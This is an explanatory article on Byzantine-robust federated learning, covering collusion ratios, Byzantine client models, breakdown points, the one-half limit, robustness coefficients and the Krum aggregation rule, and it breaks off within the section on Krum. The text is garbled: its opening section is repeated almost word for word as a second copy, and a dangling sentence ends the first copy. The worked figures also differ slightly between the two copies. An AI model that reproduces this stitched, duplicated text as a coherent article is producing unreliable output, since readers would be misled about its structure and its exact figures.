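# Collusion ratios and breakdown points in Byzantine-robust federated learning

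## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the collusion ratio

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties that do not want to share it. For example, a keyboard app learns best from what people actually type, but that text can include passwords. A group of hospitals might want to train a diagnostic model on all their patients' data without any hospital giving up its records. Each party, or *client*, trains on its own data and sends a central server only a proposed change to the model, called an *update*. The server combines the updates into one and applies it.

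Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check how a client arrived at its update. A faulty client may send nonsense, and hostile clients may send harmful updates, alone or in coordination. Researchers have therefore designed robust *aggregation rules*, functions that combine many updates into one and should let training succeed despite such updates. They usually state a rule's strength as the highest *collusion ratio*, or share of hostile clients, that it tolerates. A stated maximum of, say, 30% or 49% takes some work to interpret.

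### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and set out its standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server sends the model's current parameters, a long list of numbers, to all the clients or a random selection of them. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, and uses the result to change the model.

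In the FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) algorithm, each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the model's error on that client's data fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes many such steps on its own data before sending the result to the server. For example, a client with 600 examples that uses batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 20 × 600 / 50 = 240 steps before it reports back. FedAvg reduces to FedSGD when each client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch.

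McMahan and colleagues wanted fewer rounds because communication is the main constraint when the clients are phones, and FedAvg cut the number by a factor of 10 to 100. However, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) point out in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* that the convergence proofs for two well-known robust rules, Krum and the geometric median, are for FedSGD, so they do not automatically apply to FedAvg.

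The distribution of data among clients also matters. If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's expected error would equal the overall error. This is the independent and identically distributed (IID) case, which much of the theory assumes. Real clients' data are mostly non-IID, since one person's text messages, for example, are not a fair sample of everybody's. McMahan and colleagues allow for a client whose local error is an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a method for detecting groups of attackers, models the honest updates as points inside a ball around their average. The ball is larger when the data are non-IID, so a hostile update can be farther from the average and still fall inside it.

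Deployments also differ in scale. In the cross-device setting, there may be millions of phones, and a small subset takes part in each round. In the cross-silo setting, there are tens or hundreds of institutions, and all of them take part in every round. An example of a small cross-silo deployment is n = 20 hospitals with datasets of equal size, where an attacker controls f = 5 of the hospitals.

### The Byzantine client

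Such a client is usually called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which presents the failure of computer components as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. Lamport and colleagues proved that with oral messages the problem has a solution only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. That figure does not carry over to federated learning, because the hospitals need not reach agreement among themselves. A single server, which most papers assume to be honest, makes the decision for them.

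In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent. A Byzantine client in their sense may send any vector, for any reason, such as a crash, skewed data or a takeover by an attacker. If it sends nothing, the server treats its update as zero. It may even act exactly as an honest client would, as in one proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025).

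Blanchard and colleagues assume a powerful attacker. Their Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and what the honest clients have sent, and they can work together. In effect, one adversary controls all f of them and chooses their updates after seeing the honest ones. Later work mostly keeps these assumptions. *ProDiGy* (2025), another robust scheme, adopts them and calls them the strongest adversarial model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) makes essentially the same assumptions. The adversary cannot tamper with the server or alter an honest client's update.

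A plain average gives no protection against this adversary. Suppose the model has one parameter and every honest hospital sends the value 1. Four of the five Byzantine hospitals also send 1. The fifth wants the average to equal some value u. It knows the other nineteen values, so it sends 20u minus their sum. For u = −10 it sends −200 − 19 = −219, and the average of all twenty is (19 − 219) / 20 = −10. For u = −1,000 it sends −20,019. The same calculation works for each parameter of a larger model, so one client out of twenty can dictate the whole update. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for any weighted sum of the updates in which every weight is non-zero. They note that the server could prevent the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know who the attacker is. In statistical terms, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is 5% here.

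An update of −219 is easy to spot among nineteen ones, but attackers who collude can each send a less extreme value. To stall training by bringing the average to zero, a lone attacker among the 20 clients must send −19, while five acting together need to send only −3 each. If all five go below −3, the model moves the wrong way. Li and colleagues show more generally that if f of n clients are attackers and each sends the honest average multiplied by −ε, the overall average changes sign once ε exceeds n/f − 1, which is 3 in this case. Honest updates on real data vary, sometimes widely, so −3 is much harder to distinguish from an unusual honest update than −19 is.

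### The ratio and its names

The collusion ratio is f/n, the number of Byzantine clients divided by the number of clients counted. For the twenty hospitals it is 5/20, or 25%. The count f includes every client the adversary controls, whether or not those clients coordinate.

The term "collusion ratio" is uncommon. Most papers refer to the fraction of Byzantine or malicious clients, or to an attacker ratio, and denote it by δ or α or write out the quotient. Notation differs between papers. Li and colleagues write M/K, where K is the total number of clients. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) uses R for the total, ε for the malicious fraction, and K for the smaller number of clients that the server samples at one time. Parsa and colleagues write b_f for the number of Byzantine clients among n.

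"Collusion" has a second meaning in work on privacy. In *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022), for example, colluders are parties who pool what they know to expose an honest client's model parameters. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) accordingly has separate counts for colluding and Byzantine users.

### Colluding and independent attackers

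Byzantine clients may or may not collude. Gu and colleagues classify attacks by where the malicious updates lie relative to the honest updates and to each other. In a non-colluding attack, the malicious updates lie outside the ball of honest ones and far from each other, as when each attacker sends its own random noise. In a colluding attack, they either lie outside the ball in one or more tight clusters, or lie inside it, nearly identical to one another, and pass for honest updates. An adversary can also combine all of these attacks.

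They illustrate the division with 100 clients, 30 of them attackers, and count the groups into which the updates fall in three cases, all with a collusion ratio of 30%. When the attackers send random noise, there are 31 groups, because the 70 honest clients form one and each attacker stands alone. When the attackers all send the same fixed vector, there are two groups. When the attackers all copy a single honest client, they and that client form one tight group of 31, while the other 69 honest clients count as 69 groups of one because honest clients' updates differ from each other. A defence that accepts the largest group would then accept the attackers' updates.

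Collusion can also make attackers easier to detect. Honest updates are never extremely similar in direction, even with IID data, so the defence in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) includes a filter that discards updates whose similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.8 in its experiments. The filter catches attackers who send copies of the same update, but it would miss those who send independent noise, so the defence needs another way to stop them.

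Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, instead define collusion by what the attackers know. They call an attack non-collusive if no compromised client shares information with another, or with an outside controller, while preparing its update. Code installed beforehand does not count as sharing. If malware on thirty infected phones makes each one send the same fixed vector, the phones are colluding under Gu and colleagues' definition because their updates coincide. They would seem non-collusive under Mouri and colleagues' definition, since they never exchange a message. A claim that a scheme withstands "colluding" clients is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which definition it uses.

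I think an example from Blanchard and colleagues shows why a worst-case guarantee should allow for coordination among Byzantine clients.

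## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the collusion ratio

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. For example, a keyboard app learns best from what people actually type, but that text can include passwords. Hospitals might want a diagnostic model that draws on all their patients without any hospital giving up its records. Each party, or *client*, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only a proposed change to the model, called an *update*. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model.

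Because the data stay on the clients, the server cannot check how a client arrived at its update. A faulty client may send a meaningless update, a hostile one may send a deliberately harmful update, and several hostile clients may coordinate their updates. Researchers have developed robust *aggregation rules*, functions that combine many updates into one and should keep training on course despite faulty or hostile clients. They usually state a rule's strength as the largest share of hostile clients it tolerates. The share of hostile clients is called the *collusion ratio*, and it takes some work to find out what a stated maximum of, say, 30% or 49% means.

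### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and set out its standard procedure. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to all the clients or a random selection of them. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server then averages the updates, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, uses the average to change the model, and starts the next round.

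The algorithm determines what each client computes. Under FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a client computes a single gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the model's error on that client's data fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. Under FedAvg (federated averaging), a client takes many such steps itself before sending the server the result. For example, a client with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 20 × 600 / 50 = 240 steps. If each client makes one pass over its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

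McMahan and colleagues wanted fewer rounds because communication is the main bottleneck when the clients are phones, and FedAvg cut the number by a factor of 10 to 100. The difference between FedAvg and FedSGD also matters for robustness. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, place the convergence proofs for Krum and the geometric median in the FedSGD setting, so those proofs do not automatically apply to a server that runs FedAvg.

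Much of the theory assumes that clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), as if the training examples had been dealt out to the clients at random. Each client's error then equals the overall error in expectation. Real clients' data are mostly non-IID, since one person's text messages, for example, are not a fair sample of everybody's. McMahan and colleagues allow for a client whose local error is an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall one. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for detecting groups of attackers, describes the honest updates as points inside a ball around their average. The ball is larger when the data are non-IID, so a hostile update can be farther from the average and still look honest.

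Deployments also differ in scale. In the cross-device setting, there may be millions of phones, and a small subset takes part in each round. The cross-silo setting has tens or hundreds of institutions, all of which take part in every round. A small cross-silo example is a group of n = 20 hospitals with datasets of equal size, where an attacker controls f = 5 of the hospitals.

### The Byzantine client

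Such a client is usually called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which presents the failure of computer components as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The paper proves that with oral messages the problem has a solution only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. That threshold does not carry over to federated learning, because the hospitals need not reach agreement among themselves. A single server, which this literature generally assumes to be honest, makes the decision for them.

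*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to gradient descent. A Byzantine client in their sense may send any vector for any reason, such as a stall, skewed data or a takeover by an attacker. If it sends nothing, the server treats its update as zero. It may even act exactly as an honest client would, as the Byzantine clients do in one proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025).

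Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, know what the honest clients have sent, and can work together. In effect, one adversary controls all f of them and chooses their updates after seeing the honest ones. Later work often keeps these assumptions. *ProDiGy* (2025), another robust scheme, adopts them under the name of the strongest adversarial model, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) adopts them in substance. The adversary cannot tamper with the server or alter an honest client's update.

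A plain average gives no protection against this adversary. Suppose that the model has only one parameter and that every honest hospital sends the value 1. Four of the five Byzantine hospitals also send 1, and the fifth wants to move the average to some value u. It knows the other nineteen values, so it sends 20u minus their sum. For u = −10, it sends −200 − 19 = −219, and the average of all twenty is (19 − 219) / 20 = −10. The same calculation works for any u and for each parameter separately, so one client out of twenty can dictate the whole update. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for any weighted sum of the updates in which every weight is non-zero. They note that the server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know who the attacker is. In statistical terms, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is 5% here.

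A single update of −219 among nineteen ones is easy to spot, but attackers acting together can each send a less extreme value. Suppose the adversary only wants to stall training by bringing the average to zero. A lone attacker among the 20 clients must send −19, whereas five attackers need to send only −3 each, and if they all go below −3, the model moves the wrong way. Li and colleagues show more generally that if f of n clients are attackers and each sends the honest average multiplied by −ε, the overall average changes sign once ε exceeds n/f − 1, which is 3 for n = 20 and f = 5. Honest updates on real data vary, sometimes widely, so a −3 is much harder than a −19 to distinguish from an unusual honest update.

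### The ratio and its names

The collusion ratio is f/n, the number of Byzantine clients divided by the number of clients counted. For the twenty hospitals, it is 5/20, or 25%. The ratio includes every client the adversary controls, whether or not those clients coordinate.

The term "collusion ratio" is uncommon. Most papers refer to the fraction of Byzantine or malicious clients, or to an attacker ratio, and denote it by δ or α or write out the quotient. The notation is inconsistent, which makes papers harder to compare. Li and colleagues write M/K, where K is the total number of clients. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) uses R for the total number of clients, ε for the malicious fraction, and K for the number of clients the server samples at one time. Parsa and colleagues write b_f for the number of Byzantine clients among n.

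"Collusion" has a second sense in work on privacy. In *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, colluders are parties who work together to expose an honest client's model parameters. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) therefore uses separate counts for colluding and Byzantine users.

### Colluding and independent attackers

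Byzantine clients may collude, but they don't have to. Gu and colleagues classify attacks by what the resulting updates look like. In a non-colluding attack, the malicious updates lie outside the ball of honest updates and far from each other, as when each attacker sends its own random noise. Colluding attackers may send updates outside the ball that lie close together in one or more clusters, or nearly identical updates inside the ball, where they pass for honest. An adversary can mix all of these attacks.

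Gu and colleagues count the groups that updates from 100 clients form under three attacks, each with 30 attackers and so a collusion ratio of 30%. When the attackers send random noise, there are 31 groups, because the 70 honest clients form one and each attacker forms its own. When the attackers all send the same fixed vector, there are two groups. When they all copy a single honest client, they form one tight group with that client, while the other 69 honest clients, whose updates naturally differ, count as 69 groups of one. In this last case, a defence that accepts the largest cluster would accept the attackers' updates.

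Collusion can also make attackers easier to detect. Honest updates are not extremely similar in direction, even with IID data, so the defence in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) includes a filter for updates that are too similar to each other, with a similarity threshold of 0.8 in its experiments. This filter catches attackers who send copies of the same update, but attackers who send independent noise would pass it, so another defence has to stop them.

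*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) instead defines an attack as non-collusive if no compromised client shares information with another, or with an outside controller, while preparing its update. Code that was already on the device does not count as sharing. If malware makes thirty infected phones each send the same fixed vector, Gu and colleagues would classify the phones as colluders because their updates coincide. Under the *XFED* definition, they would seem to be non-collusive because they never exchange a message.

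Blanchard and colleagues give an example of why a guarantee should allow for coordination between attackers. The server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker. If nineteen hospitals send 1 and an attacker sends −208, the attacker's sum is nineteen times that of any honest update, so the server ignores that update. If a second attacker replaces one of the hospitals and sends −10, the average of the twenty values becomes (18 − 208 − 10) / 20 = −10, and an update equal to the average always has the smallest sum. Here the sum is 41,382 for −10 and 43,802 for each honest update, so the server adopts −10. Neither attacker could have managed this alone. The first gives up any chance of selection to move the average to the second's value, and the pair can do this for any target.

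So a proof that covers only attackers who act independently would miss the case that breaks this rule. Worst-case definitions cover both independent and colluding attackers because they let the f malicious vectors take any values, including ones that depend on the honest vectors and on each other.

Mouri and colleagues object that large-scale collusion is unrealistic. Earlier work puts the share of clients needed for a successful attack at around 20%. In a system of a million phones, that means some 200,000 devices controlled by a server that firewalls may detect and whose loss would end the attack. In a cross-silo system, the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded institutions. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon run such an attack with real devices, but they are weaker against fake clients, which one person can run cheaply on emulators (though Mouri and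 colleagues note that a server that verifies its clients may catch them). Their own attack, in which the compromised clients never communicate, got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six existing attacks. If independent attackers can do more damage than the published colluding ones, the published attacks were not the worst case, and a defence that survives them in a test may still fail against a different attack.

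### What one percentage leaves open

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the usual robustness condition as ρ < τ, where ρ is the fraction of Byzantine clients in a round and τ is a threshold that depends on the aggregation rule, the attack model, the number of parameters and the assumptions of the analysis. The claim that a scheme "tolerates 25%" specifies none of these on its own. A reader still has to find out how many clients are corrupted, what they can do, and what counts as the scheme surviving.

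The number of corrupted clients that a percentage represents depends on the total. Twenty per cent of 20 hospitals is four institutions, while twenty per cent of a million phones is 200,000. The fraction a method tolerates is also not an estimate of how many clients will be corrupted. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists as an open question what fraction of clients one can reasonably assume to be compromised.

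An attacker with full control of a hospital's software can send any vector. One that can change only the training data might swap labels, such as marking a handwritten 2 as a 7, but the honest software still computes the update. Attackers also differ in whether they know the aggregation rule and whether they see the honest updates. The fraction of malicious clients a scheme tolerates depends on these differences. A scheme may well withstand 40% of clients with swapped labels but fail against 10% that have full knowledge of the system.

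Studies also differ in what they count as surviving an attack. Li and colleagues observe that some proofs show only that training converges to a limit, and others only that the combined update points broadly in the same direction as the true gradient. Neither result guarantees an accurate model. Experimenters mostly measure accuracy on test data, which can miss the harm altogether. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, and colluding clients can split the backdoor between them so that each contribution looks harmless. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes "dictator clients", which aim to erase what all the other clients have contributed while keeping their own contribution intact. They can do this without reducing overall accuracy. If five of the twenty hospitals succeeded, an experimenter who measured only accuracy could still conclude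 that the scheme had tolerated a collusion ratio of 25%.

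## The breakdown point and the one-half limit

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the right value. Statisticians developed the concept long before federated learning existed, because ordinary data sets also contain wrong values. Papers on Byzantine clients have adopted both the concept and its best-known figure, one half. One half is a real limit, but only under assumptions that some schemes drop, and training can go badly wrong long before the estimate breaks down in this sense.

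### Replacing values until the estimate breaks

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the concept to Hampel's dissertation of 1968 and the version for finite samples to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). Take a sample x of n numbers and an estimator T, such as the mean. An adversary picks m of the numbers and replaces them with any values at all, which gives a new sample x′. For small m there may be a limit to how far T(x′) can be from T(x). The breakdown point is the smallest m for which there is no limit, divided by n:

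(1/n) × min { m : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ }

Here the supremum (sup) runs over every x′ that the adversary can produce by replacing at most m numbers.

For the mean, m = 1 is enough because a single client can move the average to any value, so the breakdown point is 1/n.

The median is much harder to move. With an odd number of values, it is the one in position (n + 1)/2 after sorting. If the median is larger than every honest value, it and everything above it must be corrupt, which takes (n + 1)/2 corrupt values. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, and n/2 corrupt values are enough to control one of them. The breakdown point is therefore (n + 1)/2 rounded down, divided by n, or about one half.

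Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three Byzantine clients send 1,000 each. The mean is about 429. The median is the fourth value, 1.2, and it would stay there even if the three attackers each sent a billion. But if a fourth client turns Byzantine and replaces its 1.2 with 1,000, the median becomes 1,000. The median's breakdown point with seven clients is therefore 4/7, or about 57%.

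This is more than half because the definition gives the smallest fraction of bad values that causes breakdown. A published maximum in federated learning is usually the largest safe fraction, which is 3/7 or 43% here. Some statisticians also define the breakdown point as the largest safe fraction, including Loh (2023) in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, where the mean therefore has a breakdown point of 0. A third convention counts bad values added to the sample instead of replacements, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives 1/(N + 1) for the mean. The differences become negligible in large samples, but for twenty hospitals the median's breakdown point is 50% under the first convention and 45% under Loh's.

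### Why no reasonable estimator beats the median

The median has the highest possible breakdown point among *translation-equivariant* estimators, which are those where adding the same constant to every value adds that constant to the estimate. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* contains a short argument for the one-half limit.

An adversary who can corrupt ten of twenty hospitals' values can break any translation-equivariant estimator. For any positive number c, the adversary can create sample A by raising the first ten values by c, or sample B by lowering the last ten by c. Sample A is sample B with c added to every value, so translation equivariance makes the two estimates differ by exactly c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more from the original estimate. Since c can be arbitrarily large, so can this error.

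The one-half limit does not hold without equivariance, though often for trivial reasons. An estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, because no data can move it. Davies and Gather give a more sensible example, which estimates the slope of a line by least squares and then truncates the result at −n and n. This estimator converges to the right slope as n, the number of data points, grows, and its breakdown point is also 1. More generally, an estimate confined to a bounded space can never break down, as *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024) notes for its own estimators.

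This matters for federated learning because a server can easily cap the length of each update before averaging. The average is then bounded even if nineteen of the twenty hospitals are Byzantine, but those nineteen still largely determine it. Another comment, also titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, describes a tendency to suspect misuse of the concept whenever someone claims a breakdown point of 1.

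### The limit for learning

A training algorithm need not be translation-equivariant, and it receives many rounds of gradients instead of one sample. The one-half limit for learning therefore needs a separate proof, which relies on the server being unable to distinguish two situations.

Suppose the model has one parameter. Ten of the hospitals report gradients from data for which the best value is 0, and the other ten report gradients from data for which it is 10. Every hospital follows the protocol. In one world, the first ten are honest and the others have made up their data. In another, the roles are reversed. The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so a deterministic algorithm must produce the same model in both. If the parameter has to be within 4 of the best value for the honest hospitals' data, it must lie between −4 and 4 in the first world and between 6 and 14 in the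 second. No value lies in both ranges. Moving the two best values farther apart makes the unavoidable error arbitrarily large.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) prove this limit in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. They call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if its output is always within ε of the best model for any n − f honest clients. No deterministic algorithm can achieve this for any ε if f is at least n/2. Their proof uses two clients, one honest and one Byzantine. The Byzantine client copies the honest client's cost function, which measures how badly each possible model does, and shifts it by slightly more than 2ε.

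Better anomaly detection would not help, because the Byzantine hospitals behave exactly like honest hospitals with different patients. Randomizing the server's algorithm does not help much either. The server produces each possible output with the same probability in both worlds, and no output is right in both, so its two probabilities of success add up to at most 1. It therefore fails at least half the time in at least one world.

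The argument assumes that the server has no trusted data of its own, since it could use such data to test the two candidate models. It also assumes that the server has no reason to trust one hospital more than the others, and that it must return a single model. If it could return two, it could train one on each group, and one of them would be right. A scheme with a published maximum of one half or more has to drop one of these assumptions, restrict the attacker or settle for a weaker goal.

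The attacker also has to imitate honest clients well. Davies and Gather illustrate this with a sample that contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, along with the same three numbers shifted by a large constant λ. Every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down on this sample as λ grows. But if 1.51 + λ replaces 1.5 + λ, the two halves are no longer exact shifted copies, and one can define an equivariant estimator that survives. They add that a small part of the data lying very close to a straight line may be detectable even when 99% of the data are noise. A model that trains successfully while 60% of the clients send random vectors therefore does not contradict the one-half limit, which concerns the worst attack.

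The statistical bound and the lemma of Liu and colleagues therefore both set the limit at one half. The statistical bound rules out a finite estimate, but only for equivariant estimators, so it does not apply to an estimator with a cut-off. The lemma rules out an accurate output, and it applies even with a cut-off, because a finite model can still be farther than ε from the right one.

### Bounded but inaccurate

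Even when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, a finite output may be useless. Suppose that five of the twenty hospitals are Byzantine, and that nine of the fifteen honest ones send 2 and six send −1. The honest average is (18 − 6)/15 = 0.8. If the five Byzantine hospitals also send −1, there are eleven values of −1 and nine of 2, so the median is −1. The server moves the model the wrong way, even though the collusion ratio is only 25%, far below the median's breakdown point of one half, and every Byzantine value is identical to an honest one. This example illustrates why Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion".

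How much error is unavoidable? Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, propose a measure that depends on how much the honest updates vary. It builds on (f, κ)-robustness, which they describe as the currently accepted notion. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the f Byzantine clients send. If this holds for one κ, it also holds for every larger κ, so researchers can quote different values for the same rule. Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest value that works:

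κ* = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [ (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ]

F is the aggregation rule, S is a set of n − f clients that could be the honest ones, and x̄_S is the average of their updates. The sum is over the clients in S, and the supremum is over all possible updates and all choices of S.

They show that κ* can be finite only if n is greater than 2f, which is the one-half limit again, and that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. An example with three groups of hospitals shows why. Ten hospitals send 0, five send 1 and five send −1, and either group of five could be Byzantine. The honest average is then −1/3 or 1/3, and the honest variance is 2/9 in both cases. Any single output is at least 1/3 away from one of the two averages, so the squared error in that case is at least 1/9. This is half the variance, which matches the bound f/(n − 2f) = 5/10.

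This lower bound rises steeply as f approaches n/2. For twenty hospitals, it is 0.5 if five are Byzantine, 2 if eight are and 4.5 if nine are. With 49 Byzantine clients out of 100, it is 24.5, so no rule can guarantee an error of less than about five standard deviations of the honest updates. A rule proven to tolerate 49% Byzantine clients may therefore guarantee very little at that ratio. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of some of the most familiar rules, including the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately.

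The three-group example also shows that the problem comes from disagreement among honest clients. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of cost functions, a server can recover the exact best model only if any n − 2f of the honest clients would lead to the same model as n − f of them. With n = 20 and f = 5, any ten honest hospitals would have to lead to the same model as fifteen. This is true for IID data, but not in general for non-IID data.

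### Errors in many dimensions

A modern model has a great many parameters, and small errors in each of them can add up. Suppose that there are very many clients, a quarter of them Byzantine, and that the honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The Byzantine clients all send enormous positive values. Half of all the values must lie below the median, and these are two-thirds of the honest ones. The median is therefore at the two-thirds point of the honest distribution, which is 0.43 above the true mean. (It would be 1.34 above at a collusion ratio of 45%, and 2.06 above at 49%.)

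If the server takes the median of each of d parameters, the breakdown point is one half regardless of d, but the total error can grow with d. An error of 0.43 may be harmless in one parameter, but if every parameter is off by that much, the result is 0.43 × √d from the true mean. That distance is 43 for 10,000 parameters and 430 for a million.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes this problem. If ε is the corrupt fraction and d is the number of coordinates, the coordinate-wise median keeps the error in each coordinate to order ε, but the overall error can be of order ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, has the same weakness if the attackers place all their updates in the same direction from the mean. Some error is unavoidable even with unlimited data. An adversary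 can add noise to two normal distributions whose means differ by order ε and make the results identical, so no estimator can tell which mean is correct.

The factor of √d can be avoided, at least in principle. The Tukey median, which controls the error in every direction at once, achieves an error of order ε for normally distributed data. However, it is NP-hard to compute in general. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) presented what Diakonikolas and Kane call the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not depend on the dimension. These results require assumptions about the distribution of the honest data.

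Even if a bound on κ* does not depend on the number of parameters, d, the permitted error can still grow with d. The variance in the denominator of κ* is the sum of the variances of all the parameters. If each parameter has a variance of 1, the total is d, and the permitted error is √(κ*d).

### One aggregation or a whole training run

The breakdown point of the median describes a single aggregation, in which the server combines one set of values. Training repeats this step many times, and each output changes the model on which clients compute their next gradients. Training can therefore fail even if the aggregation rule gives a finite output in every round.

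Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The rule's output must be finite, and whenever the model is more than a certain distance from the best one, the output must also move it towards the best one by at least some fixed margin. With suitably shrinking steps, this ensures that the model ends up within that distance.

One of the rules they analyse, comparative gradient elimination, shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. The server discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. There are at least n − f honest gradients, so none of the gradients it keeps can be longer than the longest honest one. The output is therefore finite for any f below n, if the server knows f. The one-half bound for equivariant estimators does not apply because the rule measures lengths from zero. For the training run, however, Liu and colleagues prove resilience only if f/n is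 less than 1/(1 + 2μ/γ), where μ limits how fast an honest client's gradient can change and γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the honest clients' average cost. Since γ is never greater than μ, the guarantee always requires f/n to be below one third.

That condition isn't a breakdown point either, because training may succeed when the condition isn't met. In a small regression experiment, Liu and colleagues used six clients, one of them Byzantine, with μ = 2 and γ = 0.712. With these values, the guarantee covers collusion ratios up to about 15.1%, but the actual ratio was 16.7%. Training still ended within 0.024 of the best honest model when the Byzantine client reversed its gradients, and closer when it sent random vectors. Testing two attacks doesn't establish what the worst attack would do, but the results show that a theorem's tolerance condition may be stricter than a given attack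 requires.

The statistical definition also becomes uninformative when applied directly to a whole training run. Liu and colleagues have the server return the model to a bounded region after each step, so its distance from the right model is always finite, however many clients are Byzantine. Work on learning therefore needs a standard based on accuracy. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) ask how far the honest clients' average loss at the final model can exceed its minimum. They also use the name (f, ε)-resilience, but their ε is a difference in loss, while Liu and colleagues' ε is a distance between models.

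Allouah and colleagues define the breakdown point as the fraction of Byzantine clients at which no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee. It is a property of the learning problem, so a better aggregation rule cannot raise it. They credit the classical upper limit of one half to Liu and colleagues and prove that the limit is lower for some kinds of non-IID data.

The coefficient κ* links a single aggregation to the whole training run. According to Bareilles and colleagues, distributed stochastic gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule converges with a loss of quality at most proportional to κ. Their lower bound on κ* is nine times as high with nine Byzantine hospitals out of twenty as with five, so the best guarantee of this kind can become much weaker while the collusion ratio is still below one half.

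## What the main aggregation rules are proved to tolerate

No aggregation rule can give a worst-case guarantee once half the clients are Byzantine, but several well-known rules are proved to tolerate nearly that many. With n = 20 clients, the theorem for Krum allows f = 8 Byzantine clients and some results for the median and the trimmed mean allow f = 9, while the theorem for Bulyan allows only f = 4. Each figure comes from a tolerance condition, an inequality between n and f. The theorems also make assumptions about the honest updates, such as how noisy or skewed they are, and these can fail for a large model or a small group of clients even when the tolerance condition holds by a wide margin.

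### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to stop attacks like the one in which an update of −208 pulls the average of twenty updates to −10, the value submitted by an accomplice. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves the farthest updates out of the score, and adopts the update with the lowest score. In that example f = 2, so each score covers 16 neighbours. Each of the eighteen honest updates is identical to 17 others, so its score is 0. The accomplice's 16 nearest neighbours are honest updates at a distance of 11, so its score is 16 × 121 = 1,936, and Krum does not select it.

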